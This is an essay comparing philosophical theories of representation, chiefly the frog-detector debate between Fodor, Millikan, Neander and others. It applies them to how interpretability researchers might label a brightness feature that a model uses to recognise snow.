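On a purely causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Mistakes would then be impossible, because if a pellet triggered a state for flies, the pellet would become part of what the state represents. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, since the content becomes "fly or pellet or anything else that works". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that machine learning researchers face the same problem when they infer content from correlations alone. Their example is a state for dogs that a horse also triggers in poor light.

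Most replies appeal to biological function, which is what evolution selected the detector to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes several that disagree about the frog. Ruth Millikan focuses on the systems that use the signal, and concludes that it represents frog food because snapping kept frogs alive only when there was food in front of them. Karen Neander focuses on what the detector can respond to, and concludes that the signal represents something small, dark and moving. A frog's eye is not sensitive to nutritional value, and evolution can't have selected a sensitivity that frogs never had. Her account still allows for mistakes, because frogs with certain brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

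Fodor objected that function can't settle the matter. If flies and small dark moving things always coincide in the frog's habitat, snapping at one is just as useful as snapping at the other. The usual answer is that selection depends on causes, just as evolution selected the heart for pumping and not for the noise it makes. This answer helps, but it doesn't settle the frog's case because the fly's look and its nutrients were both causes. The look triggered the snap, and the nutrients fed the frog.

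Another difficulty for Millikan's account is that an infected fly does the frog no good, so the content might have to be "food that carries no infection", with a similar addition for every other condition of a useful meal. *How Frogs See the World* tests the account against scientific explanations of frog behaviour and concludes that it leaves out "small, dark and moving" and wrongly includes "frog food". Neander's account fits those explanations better, but it applies only to simple perception. Nicholas Agar combines the two contents into "small, dark, moving food". Daniel Dennett and David Papineau accept that the frog's signal may have no single content. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* resists this, partly because many states in the human brain might then have no definite content either.

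### A feature that follows a reliable cue

The brightness feature that helps a model recognise snow is in the same position as the frog's detector. These theories can apply to it if training counts as a kind of selection. Landau and Keren think it may, following Nicholas Shea's view that functions can arise through learning and feedback as well as evolution. The accounts would then give different labels:

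| Account | Frog's detector | Brightness feature that helps to recognise snow | Response to bright white sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | snow | a mistake |
| Neander | small dark moving thing | brightness | correct |
| Agar | small, dark, moving food | bright snow | a mistake |
| Dennett and Papineau | no single content | no single content | no definite answer |

On Fred Dretske's account, the verdict depends on further experiments. In the 1980s he argued that a state represents a distant thing rather than the cue that reveals it only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. By that standard, a feature that used brightness by day and texture at dusk would better fit the label "snow" than one that used only brightness. But Barry Loewer pointed out that learning ends at death, which leaves a finite list of cues that the state could represent instead.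 His objection is stronger for a network whose weights no longer change after training, because its list of cues is complete before anyone uses the network.

Theories based on history also have the odd consequence that face-selective units in untrained networks would not represent faces even if they responded to them perfectly, because units with random weights have no history of selection. Donald Davidson imagined a similar case, in which a lightning strike happens to create an exact copy of a person, with no past. On most of these theories, the copy's brain states would at first represent nothing. An SAE unit is a less clear case, because training selected it for reconstructing activations, not for recognising anything.

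*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates these questions by distinguishing between a state that carries information, one that carries useful information in a usable form, and one that the system actually uses. If a brain area responded identically to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces, it would carry information about "faces or sockets". Its response to a socket is a mistake only relative to a task, such as recognising people. Whether a response is a mistake can also change with how the task is described. A brightness feature's response to white sand is a mistake if the task is to name what is in the picture, but not if the task is to estimate how bright a patch is.

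Neander's answer is the most useful for a concept label, because "brightness" correctly predicts the feature's activation on white sand and on snow at dusk. Millikan's answer helps explain why the model calls the sand snow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes a similar point about a network that compares shapes, where the network's treating two different shapes as the same helps explain a wrong output. The most informative description of the feature is therefore "responds to brightness, and the model uses it as evidence of snow".
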